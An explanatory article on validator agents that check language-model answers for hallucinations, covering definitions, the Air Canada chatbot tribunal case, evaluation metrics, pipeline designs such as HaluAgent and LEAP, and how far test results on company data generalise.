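# Validator agents that check a language model's answers for hallucinations, and how far their test results generalise

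## What is a validator agent, and what is it meant to catch?

A validator agent is a language model, or a system built around one, that checks whether the evidence supports the output of another language model, called the primary model, before anyone relies on that output. Language models are programs trained on large amounts of text to generate more text, and they can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one.

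Suppose an online shop runs its support assistant on a language model. A customer who bought a coat 40 days ago asks whether the shop will take it back. The assistant replies that the shop gives refunds for up to 45 days, but the limit in the written policy is 30. A validator receives the question, the reply and the policy text, and it must detect the contradiction before the reply is sent. The system's designers decide whether to then block the reply, correct it or hand the conversation to a person.

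A similar dispute reached a Canadian tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to the airline's policy page, which excluded requests made after travel. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for the chatbot's information, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered it to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. Either way, a validator would have had to compare the reply with the policy page and find the conflict.

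### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

Such an error is usually called a hallucination, meaning content stated as fact that is false or that the evidence given to the model does not support. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation research, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers then used it for any part of a summary that the source document did not support, even if that part was true. As models grew more capable, the word came to cover plain factual errors as well.

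The words "stated as fact" matter because an assistant that replies "I'm not sure, it may be 45 days" has at least warned the customer. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35 per cent defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors surveyed, 23 thought researchers should separate hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. The paper also re-evaluated 14 recent hallucination methods and found that the detection methods among them flagged openly uncertain answers more often than confident errors.

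The definition also joins two different standards: faithfulness, which is agreement with the supplied evidence (documents, conversation or tool results), and factuality, which is agreement with the world. An answer that the supplied evidence supports is commonly called "grounded". The two standards usually go together, but the refund assistant could easily meet one without the other. Suppose it adds that the money normally arrives within five working days, which is true but not mentioned in the policy text. That statement is factual but not faithful. Now suppose that someone loaded last year's policy, which allowed 45 days, and the shop has since cut the limit to 30. The answer "45 days" then agrees with the evidence but is false, and a validator working from the same outdated page would have no basis for flagging it.

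*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, uses a different definition, under which output is a hallucination only if it is inconsistent with the model's training data or its input. By this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the site of the latest Summer Olympics, even though the 2024 Paris games have made that answer false. A model does hallucinate if it is given a document that places the 2024 games on Mars, is asked where they took place according to the document, and answers "Paris", even though the games were in Paris. This definition makes sense for people who train models. It is less useful for a validator, which can seldom consult the primary model's training data, and knowing where an error came from does not help a customer who has been given a wrong date.

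Liu and colleagues argue that every definition of hallucination assumes a source of truth and a rule for settling conflicts. In their example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and then answers that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call that a hallucination, while a researcher on general question answering might not. Whoever sets up a validator has to choose a source of truth and a conflict rule in advance. If the policy page gives 30 days and the customer's order confirmation gives 45, the validator can't determine which one applies just by reading them carefully.

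Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, turn the two standards into exact rules. Divide an answer into separate claims, and compare each claim c with the reference evidence R:

- Under the faithfulness rule, the answer is a hallucination if R fails to support at least one c.
- Under the factual-correctness rule, the answer is a hallucination if, for at least one c, either R contradicts c, or c is a specific factual claim and is untrue.

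The rules' verdicts match when a wrong answer contradicts the reference or a right answer includes a false detail. They differ when a right answer includes a true detail that the reference lacks, such as the five working days.

To measure how much this matters, the researchers had three small open models answer 300 questions each. A person labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, and seven language models judged the same answers under differently worded prompts. With a faithfulness prompt, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 raised 110 false alarms on the 300 answers from Llama-3-8B and missed one hallucination. With a factual-correctness prompt, it raised 20 and missed 13. The results for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 27 false alarms and 16 misses to 17 and 18. Newer models have since replaced both, but the lesson about prompts does not depend on the version. GPT-5.4's 110 false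 alarms count as errors only because the human labels measured factual correctness. If the labels had measured faithfulness instead, many of the 110 would probably have counted as correct detections.

### How a validator differs from other checks

*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) surveys errors in agents, which are language models that plan, call tools and act over several steps. It divides checks on finished output into self-verification, where the agent reviews its own work, and "validator assistance", where an independent system reviews it. It lists five types of external validator, shown below with an example of each from the refund desk.

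| Type | How it checks | At the refund desk |
|---|---|---|
| Language-based | Breaks the output into single facts and tests whether they hold up | Compares "45 days" with the policy text |
| Retrieval-based | Looks up outside sources, for instance with a search engine | Fetches the current policy page |
| Execution-based | Runs generated code or plans and inspects the result | Runs the date calculation that the assistant wrote |
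| Simulation-based | Tries the behaviour in a sealed-off test environment | Issues the refund in a copy of the payment system |
| Ensemble-based | Combines several of these | Compares the policy text and also tries the refund |

Not all validators need a language model. A program that runs code and compares two numbers is a validator in the survey's sense, and it becomes part of a validator agent when a language model uses the result to reach a verdict. The survey also counts actions as possible hallucinations. For example, if an assistant reports a refund it never issued, comparing its answer with the policy text won't reveal the error.

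Asking the primary model to reread its own answer takes fewer resources than any other check, but the model can miss errors that it is able to correct. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same error either in the user's message or in the model's own reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 open models without special training in reasoning, the average "blind spot" was 64.5 per cent, meaning that for every 100 successes after an error attributed to the user, there were roughly 35 after an identical error attributed to the model. Adding the word "Wait" after the error shrank the gap by 89.3 per cent, so the models had the knowledge to correct the error but were not using it. Changing the role had a modest benefit for errors that the models had made themselves, and they caught between 4.3 and 10.8 per cent of these when the errors were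 presented as someone else's.

Using a fresh session of the same model as the checker falls between self-checking and a second opinion. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors, all written by Claude Opus 4.6 according to the run logs. One review by a fresh Claude session and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the errors, only 35 of which appeared in both reviews. Two fresh Claude sessions together found 64. This suggests that a different model notices some different errors, though two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair. The surviving records of the Claude sessions also contain no raw output. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern across 37 models, which gained least from verifying their own solutions and most from a verifier of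 another family.

A fixed rule checks an answer without using a language model. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Linguistic Annotation* (2026) uses the word "validator" for such a script, which can accept a model's prediction, tidy its form or request another attempt. A predicted word can be in the script's dictionary but wrong for its sentence. Similarly, a rule that searches the assistant's reply for "30 days" would pass a reply that counts the 30 days from delivery when the policy counts them from purchase.

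Rules and validators can also work in sequence. In the clinical database system described in *Large Language Models for Structured Clinical Data Analysis* (2026), fixed rules first check things such as arithmetic, units and the form of the database query. A language model from another provider then reviews the question, query, result and draft answer, and decides whether to accept the answer, repair it or abstain. The system allows one repair and gives no answer after a second failure.

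White-box detectors read the primary model's activations, the numbers that pass through its network as it generates text, and look for patterns that accompany errors. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of hallucination detection, contrasts them with black-box methods, which need only the model's input and output text. Activations may reveal failures that the text does not show, but a detector that reads them often works only with one architecture or one saved version of a model. According to *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark that covers both approaches, white-box detectors also suit open models better than those that a company offers only through an interface. A validator agent is ordinarily a black-box method, so one can attach it to almost any primary model, but its test results may not carry over from one model to another.

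### Four outcomes and the numbers drawn from them

An answer either contains a hallucination or is sound, and the validator either flags it or lets it through. Take 100 answers from the refund assistant, 20 of them with a hallucination:

| | Contains a hallucination | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validator flags it | 16 (catch) | 8 (false alarm) | 24 |
| Validator lets it through | 4 (miss) | 72 (correct pass) | 76 |
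| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity, or recall, is the share of real hallucinations that the validator flags: 16 of 20, or 80 per cent. Specificity is the share of sound answers that it lets through: 72 of 80, or 90 per cent. Precision is the share of flagged answers that really contain a hallucination: 16 of 24, or 67 per cent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, an average that stays low if either of them is low:

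F1 = 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80) = 0.73

The validator in the table has a plain accuracy of 88 per cent, but one that passed every answer without checking it would still reach 80 per cent. Macro-F1 shows the difference more clearly. It averages the F1 for hallucinated answers and the F1 for sound ones, so the rare class counts as much as the common one. The validator in the table scores 0.83, and the one that passes everything scores 0.44.

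Many validators return a risk score, and someone has to choose the cut-off above which an answer is flagged. AUROC evaluates the scores without a cut-off. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking.

The base rate is the share of outputs that contain a hallucination before any checking. It is 20 per cent in the table, and it ranged from 30 to 72 per cent across the three question sets of Valjakka and colleagues. A validator with the same sensitivity and specificity as in the table would have a precision of about 78 per cent at a base rate of 30 per cent, and about 95 per cent at a base rate of 72 per cent.

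In these terms, switching the prompt in their experiment lowered GPT-5.4's sensitivity on the Llama answers from 99 to 90 per cent and raised its specificity from 34 to 88 per cent. Definitions also need checking in each paper. Lu and colleagues treat a correct answer as the "positive" case, so their precision is the share of accepted answers that are right, which would be 72 of 76 in the table.

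Each of these scores depends on the benchmark as well as the validator. Belikova and Rykov write a score as S(d; B), the average result of detector d over the cases in benchmark B. Scores for white-box detectors, which read a model's internal activations, can differ widely. In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), simple classifiers of this kind reached an AUROC between 0.904 and 1.000 across three model families and four datasets, but the researchers trained and tested each classifier on the same dataset. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025), comparable classifiers fell to near-random performance outside the data they were trained on.

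A validator agent reads text and brings general knowledge to it, so it may work beyond the setting in which it was tested. Most tests of validators, however, cover one narrow job, often with one company's private data. If a validator catches 80 per cent of the refund errors at one shop, that figure measures its performance on that shop's conversations, with that assistant and policy. It may not predict how well the validator would check a hospital's summaries or a law firm's 200-page contracts, or how well it would work at the same shop after a change of primary model.

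## How is a validator agent built?

A complete validator pipeline collects evidence, splits the answer into claims, matches each claim to the evidence and returns a verdict with a pointer to the source. The system then releases the answer, corrects it, sends it to a person or has the primary model generate a new one. Some designs do all the checking in one call to a language model, while others use a separate model for each step.

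### Checking one reply step by step

Suppose the refund assistant tells the customer with the 40-day-old coat: "Yes, you can still return it. We give refunds for up to 45 days, and the money normally arrives within five working days."

The validator first needs the right evidence, which here is the current policy page for the limit and the order record for the date of purchase. A system can pass on the documents that the primary model used, or it can run a fresh search. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) describes a pipeline that runs a fresh search. GPT-5.4 answers questions about heart disease from memory, and the system then fetches the five closest passages for each claim from four European cardiology guidelines.

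Next, the splitter divides the reply into three claims: the customer can still return the coat, the shop gives refunds for up to 45 days, and the money normally arrives within five working days. The splitter has to replace "it" with "the coat", because nobody can check "you can still return it" without the rest of the conversation. It should also mark statements that the evidence cannot settle. In the cardiology pipeline, for example, the splitter labels statements about the individual patient, which no guideline could confirm.

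An invented prompt for the matching step might read:

```
Check each claim using only the sources below.
Answer "supported", "contradicted" or "not found".
Name the source and quote the words that settle the claim.
```

The three claims are that the customer can still return the coat, the shop gives refunds for up to 45 days, and the money normally arrives within five working days.

Source P2 (refund policy): We refund items returned
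within 30 days of purchase.
Source O1 (order record): Coat, purchased 40 days ago.
```

The model could return:

```
[
 {"claim": 1, "verdict": "contradicted",
  "sources": ["P2", "O1"],
  "quotes": ["within 30 days of purchase",
             "purchased 40 days ago"]},
 {"claim": 2, "verdict": "contradicted",
  "sources": ["P2"],
  "quotes": ["within 30 days of purchase"]},
 {"claim": 3, "verdict": "not found",
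  "sources": [], "quotes": []}
]
```

If a validator has to quote its evidence exactly, ordinary software can check whether it made the quotations up. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) tested a "Tribunal" in which code compares every quotation with the passage it cites. A match shows that the passage contains the quoted words, but not that they settle the claim. Commercial services also cite evidence. The service described in Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* gives citations for each claim and an overall support score from 0 to 1, and treats a partly supported claim as not grounded.

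Fixed rules can then choose the action. The shop might release a reply if the sources support every claim, correct it if they contradict one, and refer it to a person if the sources conflict with each other. It also needs a rule for claims marked "not found". The claim about five working days may well be true, so a shop that cares about factuality could let it through, while one that wants strict faithfulness would delete it. The cardiology pipeline lets unverifiable claims through and rewrites only the contradicted ones. It then checks the new answer and repeats the process up to three times.

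A pipeline can have all of these parts and still raise many false alarms. Masimov and colleagues ran theirs on 160 questions, three times under each of four search settings, with GPT-4.1-mini as the validator. They then checked by hand all 606 flags it raised on the first answers. Only 284 marked real hallucinations. In 235 cases the guideline supported the claim and the validator was wrong. Another 50 claims were correct according to another source, and 37 followed a different edition of the guideline.

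The validator was also unstable. A single run caught 36 to 41 per cent of the hallucinations that the audit confirmed, while three runs together caught 71 to 80 per cent. Those shares are probably too high, because the audit covered only claims that at least one run had flagged. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, still made errors when it judged the same flags from the same passages. It confirmed 234 of the 284 real hallucinations but also agreed with 113 of the 235 mistaken flags.

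### Four designs compared

| Design | Input | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompted call to a general model | Answer or claim, with the evidence | One call, at a price that varies widely by model | Rejects sound claims |
| Claim-by-claim checking | Each claim, with passages found for it | At least one check per claim | Loses context in splitting; false alarms add up |
| Small model trained to classify support | One claim and one passage | A small fraction of a cent per claim | Passes more unsupported claims; gives no reasons |
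| Agent that plans its checks and uses tools | Question and answer; it finds its own evidence | Several model and tool calls, often many seconds | Follows a poor plan or trusts a poor search result |

A single prompted call to a language model is the easiest design to set up, and using a more expensive model does not reliably improve it. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) compared eight general models on whether a cited source supports a claim. The most expensive, Claude Opus 4.6, cost 49 times as much per decision as the cheapest, GPT-OSS-120B, but cost did not predict accuracy. The models rejected between about 86 per cent and nearly all of the claims that the researchers had altered, depending on the type of alteration. Their main fault was rejecting many citations that did support the claim.

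Reading a whole answer at once can hide a small error among correct sentences. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, avoid this by having a language model split the answer and a much smaller model check each claim. The small model, DeBERTa-v3-Large, has 435 million parameters and classifies whether one text supports, contradicts or leaves open another. The system cuts the source into 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 parts, which makes 31 pieces of different sizes, and compares the claim with all of them. The score of a claim c is:

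Score(c) = highest probability of support − highest probability of contradiction

The two probabilities can come from different pieces. If any claim scores zero or less, the system flags the whole answer.

On a set of news summaries, DeBERTa caught 52 per cent of the hallucinated ones when it read each summary whole, with a precision of 83 per cent. When it checked claim by claim, it caught between 96 and 100 per cent, but precision fell to between 58 and 64 per cent. The claim-by-claim version also split up the source, so the test does not show how much splitting the summaries contributed. The language models that did the splitting date from 2024. The most common fault was a pronoun separated from the word it referred to, which then looked like a contradiction.

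Part of the loss in precision follows from arithmetic. Under the rule in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), an answer passes only if all its subclaims do. If a validator passes 95 per cent of sound claims and its errors are independent, it will pass only about 66 per cent of sound answers with eight claims (0.95⁸). Each subclaim also needs its own search and check, so finer splitting makes the system slower and more expensive.

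A classifier that writes no text is far cheaper. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared GPT-6 Astra with Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed list of answers and attaches a probability. Jev has other uses, but in this test it did the same job as a trained support classifier. On 495 claims from 11 datasets, the average of sensitivity and specificity was 73.3 per cent for Jev and 73.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, a difference well within the margin of error. Jev cost about $0.05 per thousand claims, and GPT-6 Astra cost $8.93.

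However, Jev passed 23.2 per cent of the unsupported claims, while GPT-6 Astra passed 14.1 per cent. At these rates, if the refund assistant produced 1,000 unsupported claims, Jev would let about 232 reach customers and GPT-6 Astra about 141.

### Teaching a small model to plan its checks

The first three designs follow the same routine for every answer, which works poorly for mixed content because a search engine suits a statement about a shop's policy and a calculator suits a count of days. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Small Agent Can Also Rock! Empowering Small Language Models as Hallucination Detector*, trained a small model to choose between tools. Their system, HaluAgent, splits an answer into sentences, picks a tool for each and stores the sentence with its label and evidence. It then reviews the results together, since a wrong sum in one sentence can make the next one wrong.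 The tools include a search engine, a calculator, a code interpreter and a word counter. Another tool, which spots contradictions, still relies on GPT-4.

The researchers had GPT-4 carry out this procedure on five datasets and kept 2,017 runs that ended in the right verdict as training examples. They used these to train the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the open model Baichuan2-Chat. On two datasets outside the training data, accuracy rose from 43.5 to 70.0 per cent for the smaller version and from 49.5 to 78.4 per cent for the larger. GPT-4 scored 62.0 per cent with a simple prompt and 85.3 per cent with the same procedure and tools. Much of the gain therefore came from the procedure.

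HaluAgent chooses its tools but always works through the same three stages. In November 2025 a system called LEAP added a choice of strategy. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?*, used GPT-4o mini as the teacher and trained three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The training works as follows:

1. A "planner" reads a question and answer and writes a plan for checking them. Its prompt includes the two most relevant lessons from earlier failures.
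2. An "actor" carries out the plan with HaluAgent's tools and reaches a verdict.
3. A "critic" scores the run as A = R − V − 0.1 × N. R records whether the verdict was right, V is the critic's estimate of how well the run would go, and N is the number of tool calls. A positive score means that the plan did better than expected, even after the penalty for using tools.
4. If the score is negative, a "reflector" writes down what went wrong, a general lesson and a better plan. The planner can draw on these notes later.
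5. The researchers keep the runs with a right verdict and a positive score. From 2,000 examples, half from HaluEval (questions and dialogue) and half from MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions), they obtained 1,075.
6. The small model learns the planner's and actor's steps from these runs. It also learns to predict the critic's score from the plan alone.

The last ability allows what the paper calls proactive correction. When the trained system receives a new answer, it writes a plan and predicts the score before it calls any tool. If the prediction is below zero, it revises the plan. For the refund reply, a first plan might be to search the web for "refund 45 days", which would mostly return pages from other shops. A better plan would open this shop's current policy, read the limit and count the days since the purchase.

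Bao and colleagues compared LEAP with four methods that look for signs of uncertainty in a model's own output, three untrained systems that use tools, and a version of HaluAgent retrained on the same underlying data. The table gives results in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. It includes FIRE, which was the best of the untrained systems on average. XTRUST is a multilingual test that was not used in training.

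| | HaluEval | MMLU-Pro | XTRUST |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE, accuracy | 65.7 | 61.1 | 53.6 |
| HaluAgent, accuracy | 70.6 | 54.7 | 61.9 |
| LEAP, accuracy | 74.2 | 69.8 | 64.0 |
| LEAP, hallucinations flagged | 78.8 | 85.9 | 80.7 |
| LEAP, sound answers passed | 69.7 | 51.2 | 50.9 |

LEAP averaged 69.9 per cent across the three tests and HaluAgent 62.6. About three quarters of that lead comes from MMLU-Pro, one of the two sources of LEAP's training examples. On XTRUST the lead is two points, or about four of the 200 answers, and a program that labelled every answer free of hallucinations would have scored 56 per cent. LEAP's score on XTRUST also depended on which small model the researchers trained. It was 64.5 per cent with Llama 3.1 8B and 57.5 per cent with Mistral-8B.

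The last row matters most for a shop, because LEAP flagged almost half of the sound answers in XTRUST. Roughly half the answers in the test sets were hallucinated, a share that few assistants in use would produce. If 100 of 1,000 replies contained a hallucination, a validator with the XTRUST rates would catch about 81 of them and raise about 442 false alarms, a precision of about 15 per cent. Planning also takes time. LEAP averaged 18.5 seconds per check, a long wait for a customer in a chat window, while HaluAgent averaged 12.3.

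### Correcting only the unsupported phrase

A system that finds an error can ask the primary model for a new reply, which may contain new errors, or it can change only the unsupported phrase. Vectara launched a product that takes the second approach, the Hallucination Corrector, in May 2025 (SiliconANGLE, 2025). According to the company's description in VentureBeat, a detection model first scores the primary model's response. If the score passes a threshold, a second model makes the smallest changes that remove the error and explains them. The product's documentation, *Hallucination correction*, lists a corrected text and a description of each change as the outputs. Developers can replace the original automatically or show the correction as a suggestion.

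Vectara claims that this brings hallucination rates below 1 per cent for models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, though this is a vendor's figure for its own product. One of its engineers gave VentureBeat an example of a harmful correction, in which a corrector changes a science fiction novel's red sky to blue in the summary.

Correcting only the wrong number can leave the rest of an answer wrong. If a corrector replaces "45 days" with "30 days" in the refund reply, the reply still begins "Yes, you can still return it". Every claim that depends on the number has to change too. *Rewrite, Then Veto* (2026), which studied language models that repair scanning errors in digitised text, suggests one way to do this. When the study gave Qwen3-8B the exact location of each error and asked for replacements one by one, the error rate rose from 0.0275 to 0.0562. Letting the model rewrite the whole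 passage and then undoing every edit that did not touch a known error worked better. For a validator, the known errors would have to include the "Yes" as well as the number.

Detecting errors and correcting them are separate skills. *FRED* (2025) tested models on financial and general text and found that a version of Phi-4 was better than OpenAI's o3 at detecting errors but worse at editing. False alarms are more dangerous when a corrector acts on them. In the cardiology pipeline, the validator still flagged 49 real errors in the final answers, 17 of which the correction stage had introduced. The audit also found 15 distinct claims that were correct before the validator flagged them and the rewriting made them wrong.

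This is a reason to require stronger evidence for correcting an answer than for flagging it. When all four search settings in that study flagged the same claim, it was a real hallucination 56 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent when only one did. A system could rewrite the claims that several checks flag and send the other flagged claims to a person.

### Should the validator see the primary model's reasoning?

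Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. A validator could read this reasoning, which may reveal a mistake that isn't visible in a short answer. For example, if the assistant's reasoning mentions last year's policy, the validator can check the answer against the current one.

The argument against showing a validator the reasoning behind an answer is that fluent reasoning can persuade it to accept a wrong one. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, tested whether reasoning helps or misleads judges, using 500 factual questions. Qwen3-8B answered only 23 per cent of them correctly, and other models judged its answers without any reference documents. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw the reasoning, it rejected 92 per cent of the wrong answers, up from 71 per cent, but accepted only 56 per cent of the right ones, down from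 91 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B rejected only 23 per cent of the wrong answers without the reasoning, and 8 per cent with it. Even the strong judges accepted more wrong answers when the reasoning came from a more capable model, DeepSeek-V3.1.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) shows how this happens. For at least 89 per cent of the answers the judge wrongly accepted on a set of visual puzzles, it adopted the other model's rule and reran its examples without testing the rule on the puzzle itself. A validator that rejects answers for bad reasoning would also reject some correct ones. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), a model trained on school mathematics wrote invalid reasoning for 31.6 per cent of its correct answers to the hardest problems.

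These results suggest that it is better to hide the reasoning from a small validator. A strong validator may benefit from seeing it when missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm. Pavlíček and colleagues compromise by showing the auditing model the quoted evidence but not the conclusion that another model drew from it. The validator does need to see tool results, such as the record of a refund, because they are evidence.

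### May the validator answer "uncertain"?

A validator that can only answer "supported" or "unsupported" has to guess when the evidence is weak. An "uncertain" option lets it pass such cases to a better source or a person. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) adds an "unknown" option to a true-or-false check and treats this as a trade-off between accuracy and coverage, the share of cases that get an answer.

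Do Rosario and Atef found that Jev passed 23.2 per cent of unsupported claims when it had to judge every claim. When it judged only the 35 per cent of claims on which it was most confident, it passed 2.1 per cent of the unsupported ones among them, but something else then had to judge the other 65 per cent. When they sent Jev's less confident cases to GPT-6 Astra, accuracy was about the same as using GPT-6 Astra alone, at a third of the cost. Sending the same number of randomly chosen cases worked just as well, so Jev's confidence was not much help in finding its mistakes.

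The drawback of letting a validator abstain is that it can do so too often. Pavlíček and colleagues gave several systems the same 300 claims and the same evidence. A judge with 9 billion parameters was right on 186 claims, while one from the same family with 27 billion was right on only 156. The larger judge abstained far more often and was no more accurate when it did decide. Asking the smaller judge five times and taking the majority answer gave 196 correct verdicts. The Tribunal, in which several models propose and audit evidence, abstained on almost half of the claims and was right on between 153 and 164. Abstention was also an unreliable safeguard, since the systems still reached a verdict on 7 to 14 per cent of claims when the researchers removed the relevant evidence.

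The threshold for "uncertain" therefore needs testing, and Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain*, offer a method. Their judge first relies on its own knowledge, searches the web if it is unsure, and abstains if it is still unsure afterwards. The operator chooses the highest acceptable error rate, α, among the verdicts that the judge does return. With R(t) as the true error rate at an uncertainty threshold t, the aim is:

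Pr(R(t) ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the accepted risk of missing the target, for instance 5 per cent. To find t, the operator runs the judge on a sample with known answers and calculates an upper limit for the error rate at each threshold. If 10 of the judge's 200 verdicts at a given threshold were wrong, the observed error rate would be 5 per cent, but the upper limit would be about 8 per cent. That threshold would meet a cap of 10 per cent but not one of 5 per cent. Strictly, the guarantee covers a threshold fixed in advance, so searching through many thresholds requires a further correction.

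The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the sample. A shop that calibrated its validator on last year's conversations would need to label a new sample after it changed its policy or primary model.

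## What have tests on company data measured?

Three studies published between April 2025 and January 2026 tested validators meant for companies. One used requests from a deployed assistant, one used calls to a car-industry call centre, and one used several datasets, including a new benchmark built partly from support tickets. Each has a headline figure of 85 per cent or more, but one figure is for agreement with another model, one is for the fall in the number of fragments that fail a text comparison, and one is for how well hallucinations were detected on a dataset that also supplied training examples.

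### Agreement with GPT-4o in a deployed assistant

In *Balancing Sustainability and Performance* (2026), Ngo-Ho, Chauvin and colleagues at the consultancy Capgemini and the software company Salesforce tested whether smaller models could save energy, with a validator as their test case. They took 1,000 requests from a multi-agent system in commercial use. Before this system sends a reply, a validator reads it along with the conversation and the supplied context. The validator labels the reply "grounded", "ungrounded" or "small talk", and gives a reason and a list of sources. The system sends grounded replies and retries ungrounded ones. In one sample verdict, the validator accepts a claim that an order is eligible for return, because the system had called a function to check.

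The paper does not name the system. In Salesforce's guide to Agentforce, its platform for building agents, Kharrat and van Leuken describe a similar step. They say the platform checks that each reply is based on information from the agent's actions or instructions, follows those instructions and stays within the agent's scope.

The requests averaged about 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest had 25,500. That is long for a customer chat but far shorter than a 200-page contract. The deployed validator ran on the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the researchers treated its labels as the correct answers. It had labelled 916 replies grounded, 20 ungrounded and 64 small talk. The researchers then gave the same task to 28 open models and calculated each one's macro-F1 against those labels. Separately, GPT-5 rated the quality of the outputs from 0 to 1. The table shows some of the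 better models.

| Model | Macro-F1 against GPT-4o's labels | GPT-5's quality rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.000, by definition | 0.978 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.918 | 0.992 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.917 | 0.956 |
| Falcon3-7B | 0.910 | 0.885 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.786 | 0.958 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 0.488 | 0.975 |

On such lopsided data, a program that always answered "grounded" would agree with GPT-4o 91.6 per cent of the time. Its F1 would be 0.956 for the grounded replies and zero for the other two classes, which gives a macro-F1 of only 0.32:

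(0.956 + 0 + 0) / 3 = 0.32

However, macro-F1 gives a third of the weight to just 20 ungrounded replies. Changing the verdict on one of them can move the score by about 0.01, which is more than the gap between Qwen3-32B and Falcon3-7B. The test therefore can't rank the top three models.

It would also give only a rough estimate of a validator's sensitivity. The published scores combine all three classes, so they do not show how many of the 20 ungrounded replies each model caught. Suppose that one caught 15, a sensitivity of 75 per cent. A standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval, where p is the observed share, n is the number of cases and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

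(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a validator catches 15 of 20 ungrounded replies, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 53 to 89 per cent, so it might miss nearly half of all ungrounded replies or only about one in nine. Narrowing the interval to roughly five percentage points either side would require around 290 ungrounded replies. If only 2 per cent of replies are ungrounded, the company would have to collect more than 14,000 requests to find that many.

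#### Agreement is not correctness

The interval allows for the small number of cases but not for mistakes in the answer key. Suppose that ten of the 916 replies GPT-4o labelled grounded were actually ungrounded, and that it made no other errors. A perfect validator would flag all 30 ungrounded replies, but ten of those flags would be scored as false alarms. Its F1 for ungrounded replies would be 0.80 and its macro-F1 about 0.90, while a model that repeated GPT-4o's ten mistakes would score 1.00. A model that scores 0.92 could therefore be better or worse than GPT-4o.

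Nobody labelled the 1,000 replies by hand, so the study can't show how good GPT-4o's verdicts were. Other comparisons give reason for caution. Researchers often measure agreement between two sets of labels with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so the program that always answers "grounded" has a kappa of 0 despite its 91.6 per cent agreement. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three model judges with the human labels in RAGTruth, a public benchmark of answers based on supplied documents. Kappa was 0.317 for a judge from the Qwen family, 0.203 for one from Llama and 0.029 for one from Gemma. The judges passed only 26, 22 and 2 per cent, respectively, of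 the answers that people had marked as clean. *Beyond Final Answers* (2026) found a kappa of 0.456 between a model judge and people in industrial agent workflows. These were different models on different tasks, and GPT-4o may well have done better in a system whose prompts were written for it, but a company would have to check a sample by hand to know.

#### Why the two scores disagree

GPT-5 rated Qwen3-32B above GPT-4o, a ranking that macro-F1 could never produce. Phi-4-reasoning had the lowest macro-F1 in the table, but GPT-5 rated it almost level with GPT-4o. The two scores probably differ partly because they penalise different things. The validator has to return its verdict in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. Macro-F1 counts an output as an error if the software can't read it or if the label is not one of the three allowed. GPT-5 judged whether the output was accurate,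 relevant and clear. A model could therefore reach a sensible verdict and get a high rating from GPT-5, but still fail in the real system.

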